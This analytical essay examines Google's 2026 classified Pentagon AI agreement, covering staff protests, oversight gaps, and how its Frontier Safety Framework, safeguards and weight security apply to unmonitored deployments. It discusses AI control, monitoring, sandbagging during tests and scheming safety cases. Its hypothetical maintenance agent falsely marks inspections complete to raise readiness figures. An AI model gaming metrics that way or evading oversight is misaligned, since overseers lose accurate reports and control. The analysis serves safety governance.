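On April 27, the day Google signed the deal, more than 600 employees sent Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to refuse classified military work. "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power," they wrote, adding that the systems make mistakes (Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026)). More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. A week later the letter had about 1,000 signatures, the anonymous researcher told Nolan. Some employees hadn't heard of the letter or the deal.

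Their main argument was that nobody at Google can properly oversee a classified use. If employees can't learn how the Pentagon uses Gemini, they can't tell whether the Pentagon has broken a promise. They concluded in the letter that Google could be sure of avoiding harmful uses only by rejecting all classified work.

The first part of this argument is strong, and the known terms of the April agreement do little to address it. But the conclusion goes further than necessary if the aim is to reduce harm rather than prevent it entirely. Google could have asked for cleared employees to monitor the system, as OpenAI says it did. A complete refusal would also rule out harmless work, such as summarizing maintenance reports at a Secret site. Turner thought the letter set the wrong limit, but he signed it because he preferred a bad limit to having none.

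Earlier protests may have affected the Pentagon more than Google. In late February, Turner and some colleagues collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. In March, Dean and other Google employees signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times then reported that the signatures had added to some officials' worries that Google might back out of military work, as it had after Project Maven. Google still signed a deal, and the Pentagon accepted it as a supplier.

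### Resignations

René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on the security of Google's Android phone system, announced his resignation in June. Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that Mayrhofer considered the decision "unavoidable". According to the blog post *Only choice to resign* (2026), Mayrhofer said he had signed the 2018 letter against Maven and argued that the new agreement conflicted with the Principles Pichai published that year. Google had already withdrawn the relevant clauses, so he could accuse it of abandoning a promise but not of breaking its current rules.

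Turner's own criticism is mostly about relying on individuals. Hassabis had once wanted a legal structure that would keep DeepMind's technology safe without anyone having to trust Google. A shorter version of Turner's essay, published in Transformer, quotes Hassabis as saying that he instead tried to create "real trust" and a seat "at the table". Turner replied that this seat had produced no binding concessions in the Pentagon agreement.

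Hassabis doubted that a governance board would do the right thing "when it came to the crunch". Turner agreed that a board might fail, but said an executive faces the same pressure, has company shares and friendships at stake, and has no duty to explain the decision. He noted that Kirsch had independently reached the same conclusion in the essay "Trust is not Governance". Kirsch later told the BBC that Google's oversight was not meaningful or sufficient for deploying AI safely in military and classified settings.

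Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but outsiders can't check this. In August, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind's daily operations from Hassabis, and Dean left Google (Fortune, 2026). Dean had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, but there is no public evidence that he left because of the Pentagon. These changes exposed another weakness of relying on personal trust, because no written rule gives their successors whatever influence Hassabis and Dean had over military contracts.

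Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, left Google DeepMind on October 20. She had been working on AI to route electricity more efficiently, but stopped work the day after the Pentagon deal became public, taking a mix of sick leave and holiday. She also objected to Project Nimbus. She wrote in her resignation letter that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society", according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

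Liguori told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticizing Google for the rest of her life. Breese (2026) reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that her challenge helped force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff. The reversal matters for oversight because the public has learned most of what it knows about Google's military work from employees and leaks. The law would still require employees who handle classified information to keep it secret.

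The BBC reported that other employees had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total. The few named resignations don't show how many of Google's employees oppose the deal, since quitting is hard and some who object may prefer to stay.

### The union's demands

On May 5, DeepMind employees in Britain asked Google to recognize two trade unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. They want to stop Israel and the US military from using Google's AI, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Theirs would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026).

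The employees also want Google to commit not to work on weapons or harmful surveillance, and they want the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Some have considered "research strikes", in which they would stop improving products such as Gemini.

Google could more easily give staff the right to refuse military work than end its military contracts, but that right would achieve less. An engineer who makes Gemini better at reasoning improves it for both the Pentagon and the public, so there may be no separate military project to refuse. British law also gives the union limited help, because an employer compelled by the state to recognize a union has to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but not over its choice of customers.

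### Google's defense

Google says it already has a consistent process for reviewing contracts, safe channels for employees to raise concerns, and rules against retaliation. It told The Information that it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" supporting national security. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm* also includes this statement.

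Google can also cite Maven as a reason to stay involved. Palantir took over that program, which has since grown to $13 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. By staying this time, Google might at least influence how the Pentagon uses AI. It also had reason to fear the consequences of refusing, since the Pentagon had just excluded Anthropic.

These arguments support signing some agreement, but they don't explain why Google accepted weaker published or reported limits than OpenAI did, or why it can't disclose who reviews its contracts. The government may classify how it uses Gemini, but the membership of a company's ethics committee isn't a military secret.

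Turner also reports that Hassabis told employees the AI Principles hadn't changed. That claim is misleading, because the 2025 revision kept the weighing of benefits against risks but removed the four exclusions. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the revision.

### Checks from Congress and the Pentagon

On July 6, Senator Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Pete Hegseth asking for the full contracts with Google and the seven other suppliers the Pentagon had named on May 1. She wanted to know how the terms differed, what changes the parties had proposed during negotiations, and whether the Pentagon had offered anyone limits that it refused to offer Anthropic.

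Warren also asked whether the Pentagon uses AI to select targets and, if so, how it checks the results. She asked whether it runs AI on bulk data about Americans, including data it has bought, and how it tests which supplier's model is best for a particular job. The answers would reveal more than the contract alone, because a permissive contract can lead to cautious use, or the reverse.

Senator Warren asked for answers by July 20, preferably in unclassified form. No public reply is known. The Pentagon could have answered in secret, and a single senator can't compel it to answer. Warren complained that after an earlier request in March, the Pentagon had disclosed only that the agreements covered "lawful operational use" on classified systems.

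The letter also says that the Pentagon plans to put the suppliers' models on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 7 isn't on the published scale for cloud services and presumably refers to networks classified above Secret. A check limited to unclassified systems would therefore miss a large part of the program.

Congress could go further than sending letters by using the annual defense bill to require human approval of AI-selected targets, independent testing, or reports to the committees that oversee classified programs. Such a law would bind the Pentagon whichever network or supplier it used, so it couldn't avoid the requirements by switching from Gemini to Grok. Members of Congress with access to classified information could also see evidence that Google's reviewers can't.

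For now, the main limit on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09. It requires testing before such weapons enter service and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Warren pointed out that no US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, and asked how the Pentagon decides what level of judgment is appropriate and whether it plans to change the directive.

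The directive applies to the Pentagon's weapons, however secret they are, but Gemini may never be part of a weapon. An analyst might ask Gemini which of 200 buildings is most likely to be a command post, and a pilot might bomb that building the next day. The aircraft wouldn't be autonomous and a person would have made every decision, but an error by Gemini could still kill the people inside.

### Outside auditors

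In September 2026, Google and five other AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in which they agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported on December 3.

Even without seeing classified prompts, the auditors could ask Google for the ethics review of the April agreement, find out who approved it, and check whether the company followed its own procedure. They would need security clearances and the Pentagon's cooperation to examine how the Pentagon uses Gemini, and Google can't grant either. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls aren't due until the end of January 2027, so it is too early to tell how much the audits will cover.

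### The Framework's legal force

The AI Principles are voluntary, but two laws give documents like the Frontier Safety Framework some legal force. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Google may therefore break the law if it breaks a firm promise in its Framework, though vague wording would make a violation harder to prove.

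SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful military operation planned with Gemini wouldn't count, however many people it killed. The exclusion would not protect an employee who used the same system to make a nerve agent for a private attack, but California would have trouble investigating if the evidence were on a classified network.

The EU AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the European Commission can fine them if they don't. Google has signed the accompanying code of practice, which calls for a written safety framework. These duties apply to Gemini because Google sells it in Europe, even though the Pentagon is also a customer.

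However, the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If the German armed forces added Gemini to their air-gapped cloud and used it only for defense, the Act would not cover that system, though it would still cover a civilian ministry's system running the same model. The Commission could still ask Google how it tested Gemini before selling it in Europe, but the Act would give it no authority over how German officers then used the model.

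## What the Framework asks of a deployment Google cannot watch

California can penalize Google for breaking a promise in its published safety framework, so the exact wording of the Frontier Safety Framework matters. The latest known version is 3.1, from April 2026. Google has to review the document at least once a year, and *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) was still covering the April changes in late September.

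The strictest parts of the Framework apply only when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. In October 2026, Google could not rule out that its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, had reached two of these levels, one for biological weapons and one for cyberattacks. Argon is on Google's list of models for Gemini for Government.

### What Google found in Argon

A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The cyber level also requires severe harm but applies whatever resources the attacker has. Google measures both against a world without generative AI, so a model can reach a level even if a rival's model already gives the same help.

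It is hard to prove that a model has not reached a capability level. If testers can't get it to plan a working attack, it may lack the ability, or they may not have tried hard enough. Google tries to reduce this doubt by giving the model extra tools and computing power during tests. In its safety report on Argon, Google also considers whether the model noticed it was being tested and did worse on purpose.

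On September 30, Google said it would withhold Argon from the public for the time being (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Its first users were selected cyber defenders (Kovacs, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, 2026). Google said the model had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. On October 13, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

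The safety report covers the training, filters and account enforcement that protect any Gemini model. It also has sections on "AI control", which means monitoring a model and preventing it from taking harmful actions, and on "trusted access" for selected customers. The only program listed under trusted access is Fairwind, which gave the cyber defenders early access to Argon.

Google tested the safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse. Its coverage tests presumably measure how many kinds of harmful request the safeguards catch, and its robustness tests how well they withstand jailbreaks. Independent testers also examined Argon for CBRN, cyber and manipulation risks. AI research has its own CCLs, and Google found no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole. Some parts were becoming automated, but people were still involved.

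If an agency runs Argon with fewer filters, or with nobody reading the logs, Google's test results for the same model with full protections would make the agency's system look safer than it is.

### From the first test to release

Google's process for misuse has five steps:

1. **Capability assessment.** Before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, Google tests how close it is to each CCL. It also tests for Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. Google repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk.
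2. **Safeguards.** If the model has reached a level, Google develops a set of safeguards against that danger. These "may include" safety post-training, monitoring, account moderation, jailbreak detection and patching, user verification, and bug bounties.
3. **Residual risk assessment.** Google tests the safeguards and estimates how much risk remains. For a CCL it also writes a safety case, an argument with evidence that the severe risk is now acceptable.
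4. **Approval.** An "appropriate governance function" inside Google has to find the remaining risk acceptable before any external deployment.
5. **Updates.** After release, Google may revise its assessment and safeguards in response to monitoring and reported incidents. Material changes to a safety case go back to the governance function.

Google firmly commits to the residual risk assessment and the approval, but it can choose which safeguards to use and whether to update them. It can therefore follow the Framework without monitoring how a customer uses the model, as long as its reviewers have good reason to think the risk is acceptable without that monitoring.

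The Framework lists several factors Google could consider. One is the chance that someone will circumvent, deactivate or subvert the safeguards, which matters for a customer that can have its filters changed. Another is what other publicly available models can do. If a rival's public model is equally dangerous and less protected, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. That reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company uses it, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest.

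Google may also look at how often people have tried to misuse similar models. This works well for a public chatbot with millions of monitored conversations. But if a network sends Google no reports, reviewers can infer almost nothing from a lack of known incidents, and they could easily mistake it for evidence that misuse is rare. The fifth step has the same weakness, because Google can't update an assessment in response to incidents it never hears about.

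Whether Google must assess each government deployment separately is also open to interpretation. Google publishes its findings by model, as in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and the Argon report. But the approval rule requires Google to have sufficiently reduced the added likelihood of harm from "the proposed external deployment", and Google describes the process as a way to tailor safeguards to "each risk and use case". The natural reading is that one assessment can cover several deployments only if it considers the conditions in each. On that reading, an assessment that assumed Google was monitoring Argon would not cover a site where Google does not monitor it.

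The requirements also depend on the model. If Google finds that a model has reached no CCL or TCL, it treats the risk as acceptable and skips the later steps. An air-gapped site running an old version of Gemini may therefore need nothing more under the Framework. The model would still have some protection, since Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safety measures as part of normal development, before a model reaches a CCL.

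Google promises further tests when it deploys a new version itself, but the Framework has no procedure for a version that a customer fine-tunes and keeps.

### Could a military network count as low-risk?

Google can skip the capability assessment for a "low-risk external deployment", a term it defines as "small scale and private releases restricted to particular external groups or organizations". It gives the example of a release to a few trusted testers.

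GenAI.mil is private and restricted to one organization, but it has many users. Even if only a fraction of them chose Gemini over the other chatbots, they would number far more than a handful of testers.

A classified network is harder to judge because the number of users is secret. A network used by 40 analysts might qualify, but one that serves most of the Pentagon's cleared staff would not. Google gives no maximum, so its reviewers would have to decide how many users are too many.

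The number of users is a poor guide to danger, because a small group of weapons specialists could do much more with a harmful answer than thousands of office workers could. Google's definition covers only who gets the model and how widely. It includes no condition about whether Google can monitor those users or whether they can remove filters.

The exception may not matter much in practice, because Google says it supplies its commercial models to the Pentagon, and it has to assess those before public release anyway. The exception would matter more if the Pentagon got a new model before the public did. Even if Google skipped the test in that case, the governance function would still have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, on the assumption that the model might have reached a level, and it would need a safety case if that level was a CCL.

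### Lawful attacks and "threat actors"

In the Framework, misuse means "threat actors" using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm, through either a deployed model or a stolen copy. The term isn't in the Framework's glossary.

Two people on the same classified network might each ask Gemini to find a flaw in a piece of software and write code that exploits it. One is a military operator with lawful orders to disable an enemy's air-defense radar. The other is a contractor who plans to sell criminals a way into an American bank.

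The contractor is clearly a threat actor, but the operator probably isn't, because security specialists normally use the term for an adversary and "misuse" suggests use that breaks the rules. The CBRN level somewhat supports this reading, because it concerns helping people with low to medium resources, which doesn't describe the US military.

The opposite reading also has support. Google describes the cyber risk as a model assisting in a cyberattack, with no exception for lawful ones. It also recognizes that states can be a threat, noting that well-resourced state actors might be interested in models that greatly help with cyberattacks. And if an attack on a power grid shuts down a hospital, the patients are in the same danger whether or not the attackers had legal authority.

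The narrower reading is more natural, but under it the most damaging cyber operation anyone carries out with Gemini could fall outside the Framework's rules on misuse because a government ordered it. Google would then have to rely on the AI Principles and on a contract that reportedly allows any lawful use. The narrower reading also leaves unclear whose law counts, since Google sells to several governments and an operation authorized by one country can be a serious crime in the country it targets.

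The safeguards can't easily distinguish the operator from the contractor, because their prompts may be identical. Training Gemini to refuse both would stop the operator from doing the job, and relaxing a filter for the operator would also help the contractor. They differ only in their orders, their roles and how they later use the code, and on a classified network the Pentagon holds that information. A lawful operation may be exempt from the Framework, but the contractor's operation isn't, so Google still has to consider how the Pentagon would notice such a contractor.

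### Six safeguards in three places

For each of the three hosting arrangements, the table rates the six safeguards that Google names. "Works" means Google can provide the safeguard itself. The ratings are inferences from public information about each arrangement, and a contract could change some of them.

| Safeguard | Google's accredited government cloud | Classified network, through an API | Air-gapped GDC on the customer's premises |
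|---|---|---|---|
| Safety post-training | Works | Works | Works |
| Monitoring | Works if the terms allow it | Only if the customer does it or lets cleared staff do it | Only if the customer does it |
| Account moderation | Works for a whole agency, but the agency handles individuals | Only if the customer does it | Only if the customer does it |
| Jailbreak detection and patching | Works | Only if the customer reports jailbreaks and accepts updates | Only if the customer reports jailbreaks and installs updates |
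| User verification | Only if the customer does it | Only if the customer does it | Only if the customer does it |
| Bug bounties | Works through the public version | Fails | Fails |

Safety post-training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, works wherever the model runs because it is part of the weights. At an air-gapped site, it is the only one of the six that Google can provide without the customer's help.

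Monitoring varies the most across deployments. In the government cloud, the only obstacle would be a contract or privacy rule. On a classified network, the Pentagon would have to let cleared Google employees do the monitoring. That seems practical, since OpenAI says it has cleared staff involved under its own agreement.

Account moderation means warning, restricting or banning users who abuse a model. Google could suspend an entire agency from its cloud, but that would be a drastic response to one employee's abuse. The agency controls individual accounts and can remove that employee immediately if it knows about the problem.

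Classified sites may get fixes for known jailbreaks late. Military users may also discover jailbreaks that the public never would, perhaps by presenting a forbidden request as part of a real weapons program. Google can't fix those unless someone reports them.

Government customers may be better than Google at verifying users. The operator of a public chatbot often knows little more about a user than an email address, whereas a cleared employee has gone through a background investigation and uses an official account. Verification establishes who someone is, but an employee with a clean record can still decide to misuse the model.

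Bug bounties are payments to outsiders who find and report flaws. Researchers can test the public version of Gemini, and their discoveries help government customers who run the same version. But these researchers can't test how the model behaves on a classified network with its own filters and data connections. The Pentagon could run its own test program in which specialists with security clearances attack the system, and that would probably be a good substitute for Google's bounty.

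The customer could make up for most of the oversight Google loses. A military security office with full logs, trained reviewers and the power to suspend users might protect a classified system better than Google protects its public one. For a safety case, Google would need evidence that such an office exists and looks for the dangers in the Framework. Many offices monitor networks for foreign hackers but may not check whether a trusted employee is learning to grow a pathogen.

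### Changing the filters after approval

The Pentagon can reportedly ask Google to adjust Gemini's filters under the April 2026 agreement, and it may have good reasons to do so. Google Cloud warns that one of its tools, which filters sensitive data and forbidden words, can block too much.

The Framework has no specific rule for when a customer has a filter removed. Removing a filter doesn't make the model more capable, so it wouldn't trigger a new capability assessment. But if the reviewers had approved the deployment partly because of that filter, part of the basis for their approval would be gone. Google may then revise its safety case and send material changes back to the governance function, but the Framework doesn't clearly require it to do so whenever a customer has a filter changed.

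Google could avoid this problem by assessing the system with every adjustable filter switched off. If the risk were acceptable in that state, later changes to those filters wouldn't matter. Otherwise, Google could make only some filters adjustable and require a new review before anyone changes the others. Few military offices need a model that discusses how to make a pathogen more contagious, so keeping the filter on that topic would hinder little of the Pentagon's work. The public reports on the agreement don't mention any such distinction between filters.

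Secrecy makes a new review harder, but Google could still require a cleared reviewer to approve certain changes. The reviewer could record the decision without revealing the mission.

### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented, but they show how the safeguards depend on one another. Assume that each attempt at misuse is independent and that monitoring stops any attempt it catches before harm occurs. Then:

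harmful successes = attempts × (1 − refusal rate) × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to use a public service for harm. The model refuses 95%, which leaves 50. Monitoring catches 80% of those, so 10 succeed. The table shows what happens when a deployment loses some of this protection.

| Deployment | Attempts | Refused | Caught among the rest | Harmful successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
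| All safeguards | 1,000 | 95% | 80% | 10 |
| No monitoring | 1,000 | 95% | None | 50 |
| No monitoring and weaker refusals | 1,000 | 50% | None | 500 |
| The same, with few attempts by vetted users | 10 | 50% | None | 5 |

Losing monitoring multiplies the number of successes by five, and cutting refusals to 50% multiplies it by another ten. Together they multiply it by fifty, so a customer that wants both changes adds much more risk than either change would alone.

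The last row is the best argument for relaxing the rules on a classified network. If vetting and the threat of prison leave only 10 attempts, 5 succeed, half as many as on the well-protected public service. Google similarly considers background checks and access restrictions enough to control the risk of insiders misusing its models at the current levels, and requires no additional measures. Google is presumably referring to its own employees, but cleared government staff go through similar checks.

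But the figure of 10 attempts may be a guess, because without monitoring nobody knows whether vetted users made 10 attempts or 200. If they made 200, 100 would succeed, and the reports reaching Google would look the same. Google therefore can't tell from those reports whether vetting made up for the loss of monitoring or didn't work.

Google could at least calculate how good the vetting needs to be. If the model refuses 50% of attempts and there is no monitoring, a classified deployment stays within the public service's 10 successes only if users make no more than 20 attempts. If the model still refuses 95%, they could make up to 200. The argument for vetting is therefore much easier to believe when the model's refusals stay strong. A contract that weakens refusals makes the system's safety depend almost entirely on users Google can't observe.

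Matching the public service wouldn't settle whether to go ahead. Google has to consider how much harm the proposed deployment would add, and its 5 successes would come on top of the 10 on the public service. Some successes are also worse than others, since a cleared weapons scientist might do more damage with one answer than a hundred amateurs could.

The formula also leaves out persistence. People who try again after a refusal learn from it, so their later attempts are more likely to succeed. Google can ban them after a few tries on a monitored service, but without monitoring they can continue until something works, which makes the loss of monitoring worse than the table suggests.

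### How Fairwind handles the same problem

The Fairwind Program shows that Google can put stricter conditions on a powerful model, even for governments. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced the program's launch on September 2 with more than 650 partners, including government agencies, hospitals, telecommunications companies and other organizations that run important systems. At launch, partners got Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a computer security model, and CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs software flaws.

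Those abilities are useful to attackers too, so partners have to accept terms that Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists:

- They may use the models only for defense and research. Simulated attacks must have authorization, and partners may take apart malware to study it.
- Only their internal cybersecurity, incident response and penetration testing teams get access, with an individual login for each user.
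- They must track their employees' access and use.
- They may not share or resell access.
- Google checks each organization's background, including its security history and whether it has operated ethically.

When Argon arrived four weeks later, vetted defenders got a version that Kovacs describes as free of guardrails. In terms of the formula, Google accepted a lower refusal rate and tried to compensate by choosing the users, limiting their tasks and requiring records. This trade-off is reasonable because a defender testing a hospital's network needs a model that will help attack it.

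No comparable conditions are public for the April agreement. Its reported terms let the Pentagon use Gemini for lawful attacks as well as defense, and the Pentagon chooses its own users. It probably vets them more thoroughly than most Fairwind partners vet theirs, and it may keep better records, but no public term requires it to record how they use Gemini.

Fairwind doesn't provide full supervision either, because the partner does the tracking and the published terms don't say that Google can read the records. A government agency that misuses the model could also fail to report itself. But Google has stated what partners may do and required them to keep logs, so an investigator would have a rule to apply and evidence to examine.

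The Pentagon might reject a defense-only rule, because conducting attacks is part of its job. It would have less reason to object to individual logins, a record of use and a list of teams with access to the most dangerous abilities, since it would still make every military decision itself. Google could also limit these conditions to models that may have reached a CCL, so that someone summarizing maintenance reports with an older model wouldn't be affected.

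### Misalignment without a monitor

The Framework also covers the risk of misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. This risk comes from the model itself, so security clearances for users don't reduce it much.

A model reaches Google's TCL for "stealth and situational awareness" when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Possible safeguards include limiting what the model can do, monitoring and escalation, audits, and training it to behave as intended. Most of these need someone to observe the model at work.

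Suppose a military office uses a Gemini agent to schedule aircraft repairs and tells it to keep as many planes as possible ready to fly. The agent learns that marking an inspection as complete improves its results, whether or not anyone has done the inspection. The office is pleased to see more planes available. A reviewer who compared the agent's log with the workshop's records would notice the problem, but Google couldn't make that comparison at a disconnected site. It would also miss the chance to correct the behavior in the next version of Gemini, which other customers will use too.

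An air gap provides some protection, because a model on an isolated server can't send its weights over the internet or contact outside systems. But a classified network may connect the model to intelligence databases, logistics systems or tools for planning operations, where an agent could do serious damage without reaching the internet.

Changing a content filter has less effect on this risk, because a false maintenance record contains nothing the filter would flag as harmful. Changing the "safety settings" would matter more if they included a limit on the agent's actions or a monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Google names that kind of monitoring as a possible safeguard for its own employees' high-risk uses of AI, such as building security infrastructure. A comparable use at the Pentagon would be an external deployment, and Google would have to find the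 risk acceptable, possibly without the same monitor.

A safety case written for one setting may not hold in another. Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while deceiving the people in charge. Because the case was public, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) could review it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, and they found substantive new concerns that affected its scope. They warn that developers who write their own safety cases face confirmation bias and conflicting incentives.

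### Who decides, and what Google has published

Google doesn't identify the "governance function" that approves deployments. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organization GovAI, praises the new TCLs and stronger security but calls the section on governance thin. The section doesn't explain who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. Google says only that it will involve outside experts "as needed". These gaps are worse for classified work, because outsiders can't see the results of a decision and have to rely on the procedure.

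Google may also have moved its risk assessors out of DeepMind. According to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site, 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, were to move in September to a unit that handles public policy and government relations. The move could help them understand government customers, but it also puts them beside colleagues whose job is to stay on good terms with those customers. The article doesn't establish that these specialists approve deployments, so it doesn't show that the policy unit now controls those decisions.

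Google has published no assessment of a specific government deployment. As of November 5, 2026, Google DeepMind's list of model cards included none for Gemini for Government or Gemini on GDC. Google sometimes publishes a separate card for a model that runs outside its own servers, such as the on-device version of its robotics model, but not for every variant. For example, the list has a card for Gemini 3.8 Flash but none for the Cyber version that Fairwind partners use. Google may well have assessed its government deployments internally without publishing the results.

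Google could publish part of such an assessment without revealing targets, prompts or other military secrets. It could say whether it assumed that someone would monitor the model, which safeguards a customer may switch off, and whether a cleared reviewer had examined the final configuration. The details of a particular site would have to stay secret, but a general safety case for disconnected customers wouldn't have to include them.

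Under the Framework, if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with the "appropriate government authorities". This is normally a sensible check on the company, but if the risk came from how the Pentagon had configured Gemini, the Pentagon could be both the source of the problem and the authority that receives the warning. Google could try to alert another part of the government, but only if its employees knew about the problem and classification rules allowed them to describe it.

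## Protecting model weights outside Google's own data centers

Someone who steals a usable copy of Gemini's weights can get around the Framework's deployment mitigations, such as refusal training and monitoring. The Framework therefore has separate security mitigations against theft and unauthorized changes. Google describes these as they apply to its own infrastructure, but in an air-gapped installation the weights are in the customer's building.

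### RAND's five levels

Google takes its scale of protection from RAND, a nonprofit American research organization. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, security firms and government, then defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Individual professional hackers |
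| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Many intelligence agencies |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The few operations that such a state puts first |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At level 2, a company encrypts the weights, stores them only on servers and guards the data center. At level 3, it also limits the weights to a few centrally managed locations and prevents even authorized staff from simply copying them. RAND offers these measures as a rough guide, and Google follows the goals of each level rather than the specific measures.

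### What Google recommends

Google recommends a minimum level for each Critical Capability Level (CCL). The table compares the current version of the Framework with the one from September 2025.

| Critical Capability Level | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | 2 | 2+ |
| AI research: the model has substantially accelerated AI progress | 3 | 3 |
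| AI research: the model can replace any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | 4 | 4 |

The "+" stands for extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's examples include background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, reviews of training data for tampering, and staff who can respond to an incident at any hour. These measures fill a gap in RAND's level 2, which left out insiders even though RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

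Level 2+ is meant to protect against roughly the same attackers as RAND's level 3. It is hard to tell how close the two are in practice, because Google says only that the extra measures "may include" its examples. For level 3, Google adds measures to prevent anyone from getting access alone.

Google doesn't recommend protection against state hackers for any of the misuse CCLs. For cyberattacks, it argues that defenders could adapt after a theft and that stronger security would slow innovation. For CBRN weapons, it argues that the people such a model would help most probably couldn't steal it.

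That reasoning is less convincing for a military site, which foreign intelligence services already have reasons to break into. A service that broke in to steal war plans might take the weights too. If it then leaked or sold them, people who could not have stolen the model themselves would have it.

The security mitigations in version 3.0 of Google's safety rules covered only theft. Version 3.1 added unauthorized modification, which matters for customers as well as the public. An officer who relies on Gemini's summaries could make a serious mistake if someone had secretly altered the model to leave things out.

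### Applying the levels to a customer's building

If a model has reached a CCL, Google requires adequate security for its weights as a condition of deployment. The Framework has no exception for copies outside Google. RAND lists on-premises deployment as one of five settings in which a company has to protect a model.

Google says it protects weights with its "common security infrastructure" and tests "security infrastructure at Google" by having people try to break in. Neither automatically covers a customer's data center. Some of the level 2+ measures still work there. Google can check the training data for tampering before the model leaves, and cleared government employees have already passed background checks. However, the customer would have to look for insider threats and respond to incidents itself, and Google would need the customer's permission to send in people to test the data center's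 security.

Google can also accept a different level of security if it judges that level adequate. This makes sense for classified sites, where a good military security office may provide the same protection by other means. One of Google's examples is more worrying. Google could judge a level of security adequate because other companies apply the same level to similar models. Weak security across the industry could then justify weak security at a customer's site. Google doesn't specify who makes this judgment, and it has published no security assessment of a customer's installation.

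The Framework's recommendations may not yet apply to any air-gapped site. There is no public evidence that Gemini 4 Argon, which may have reached two misuse CCLs, runs on such a site. For older models that have not reached any CCL, the Framework recommends no particular security level.

Protecting the weights would become harder if a future Gemini reached one of the AI research levels. RAND's measures for level 3 bar third-party services from accessing the weights, and its measures for level 4 bar third parties from even entering the protected setup. A customer that runs its own installation is a third party. Google isn't bound by RAND's specific measures, but it would have to explain how a copy in someone else's building met the same goal.

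### How confidential computing works

Ordinary encryption protects model weights in storage, but a chip needs them unencrypted to compute an answer. Someone who controls the machine could normally copy them from its memory then. Confidential computing, the hardware protection on Cirrascale's server, blocks everyone, including the machine's administrator, from accessing part of the memory.

Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes this as a way for three parties to work together without fully trusting one another: the owner of the model, the owner of the machines and the owner of the data. Nvidia has published a general design for running a company's private model on a customer's premises, and Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* covers the later steps in more detail. If Google followed this design, it would work like this:

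1. **Encryption.** Google encrypts the weights and signs the software that will run them. It also writes a policy that sets the conditions for releasing the decryption key.
2. **Delivery.** The customer receives the encrypted weights. Copying the file at this stage is useless without the key.
3. **The protected area.** The operator starts Google's software in a protected area of the processor and the AI chip, called a trusted execution environment.
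4. **Attestation.** The hardware produces a signed report on itself and on the software that is running. This is meant to prove that nobody has swapped or altered either one.
5. **Key release.** A key server checks the report against Google's policy. If everything matches, it sends the key to the protected area, which decrypts the weights.
6. **Use.** The model answers prompts inside the protected area. Google doesn't see the prompts or the answers.

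Confidential computing can therefore protect Google's weights without showing Google how the customer uses them. It does not detect an authorized user who asks for help with a weapon.

### Attestation without a connection

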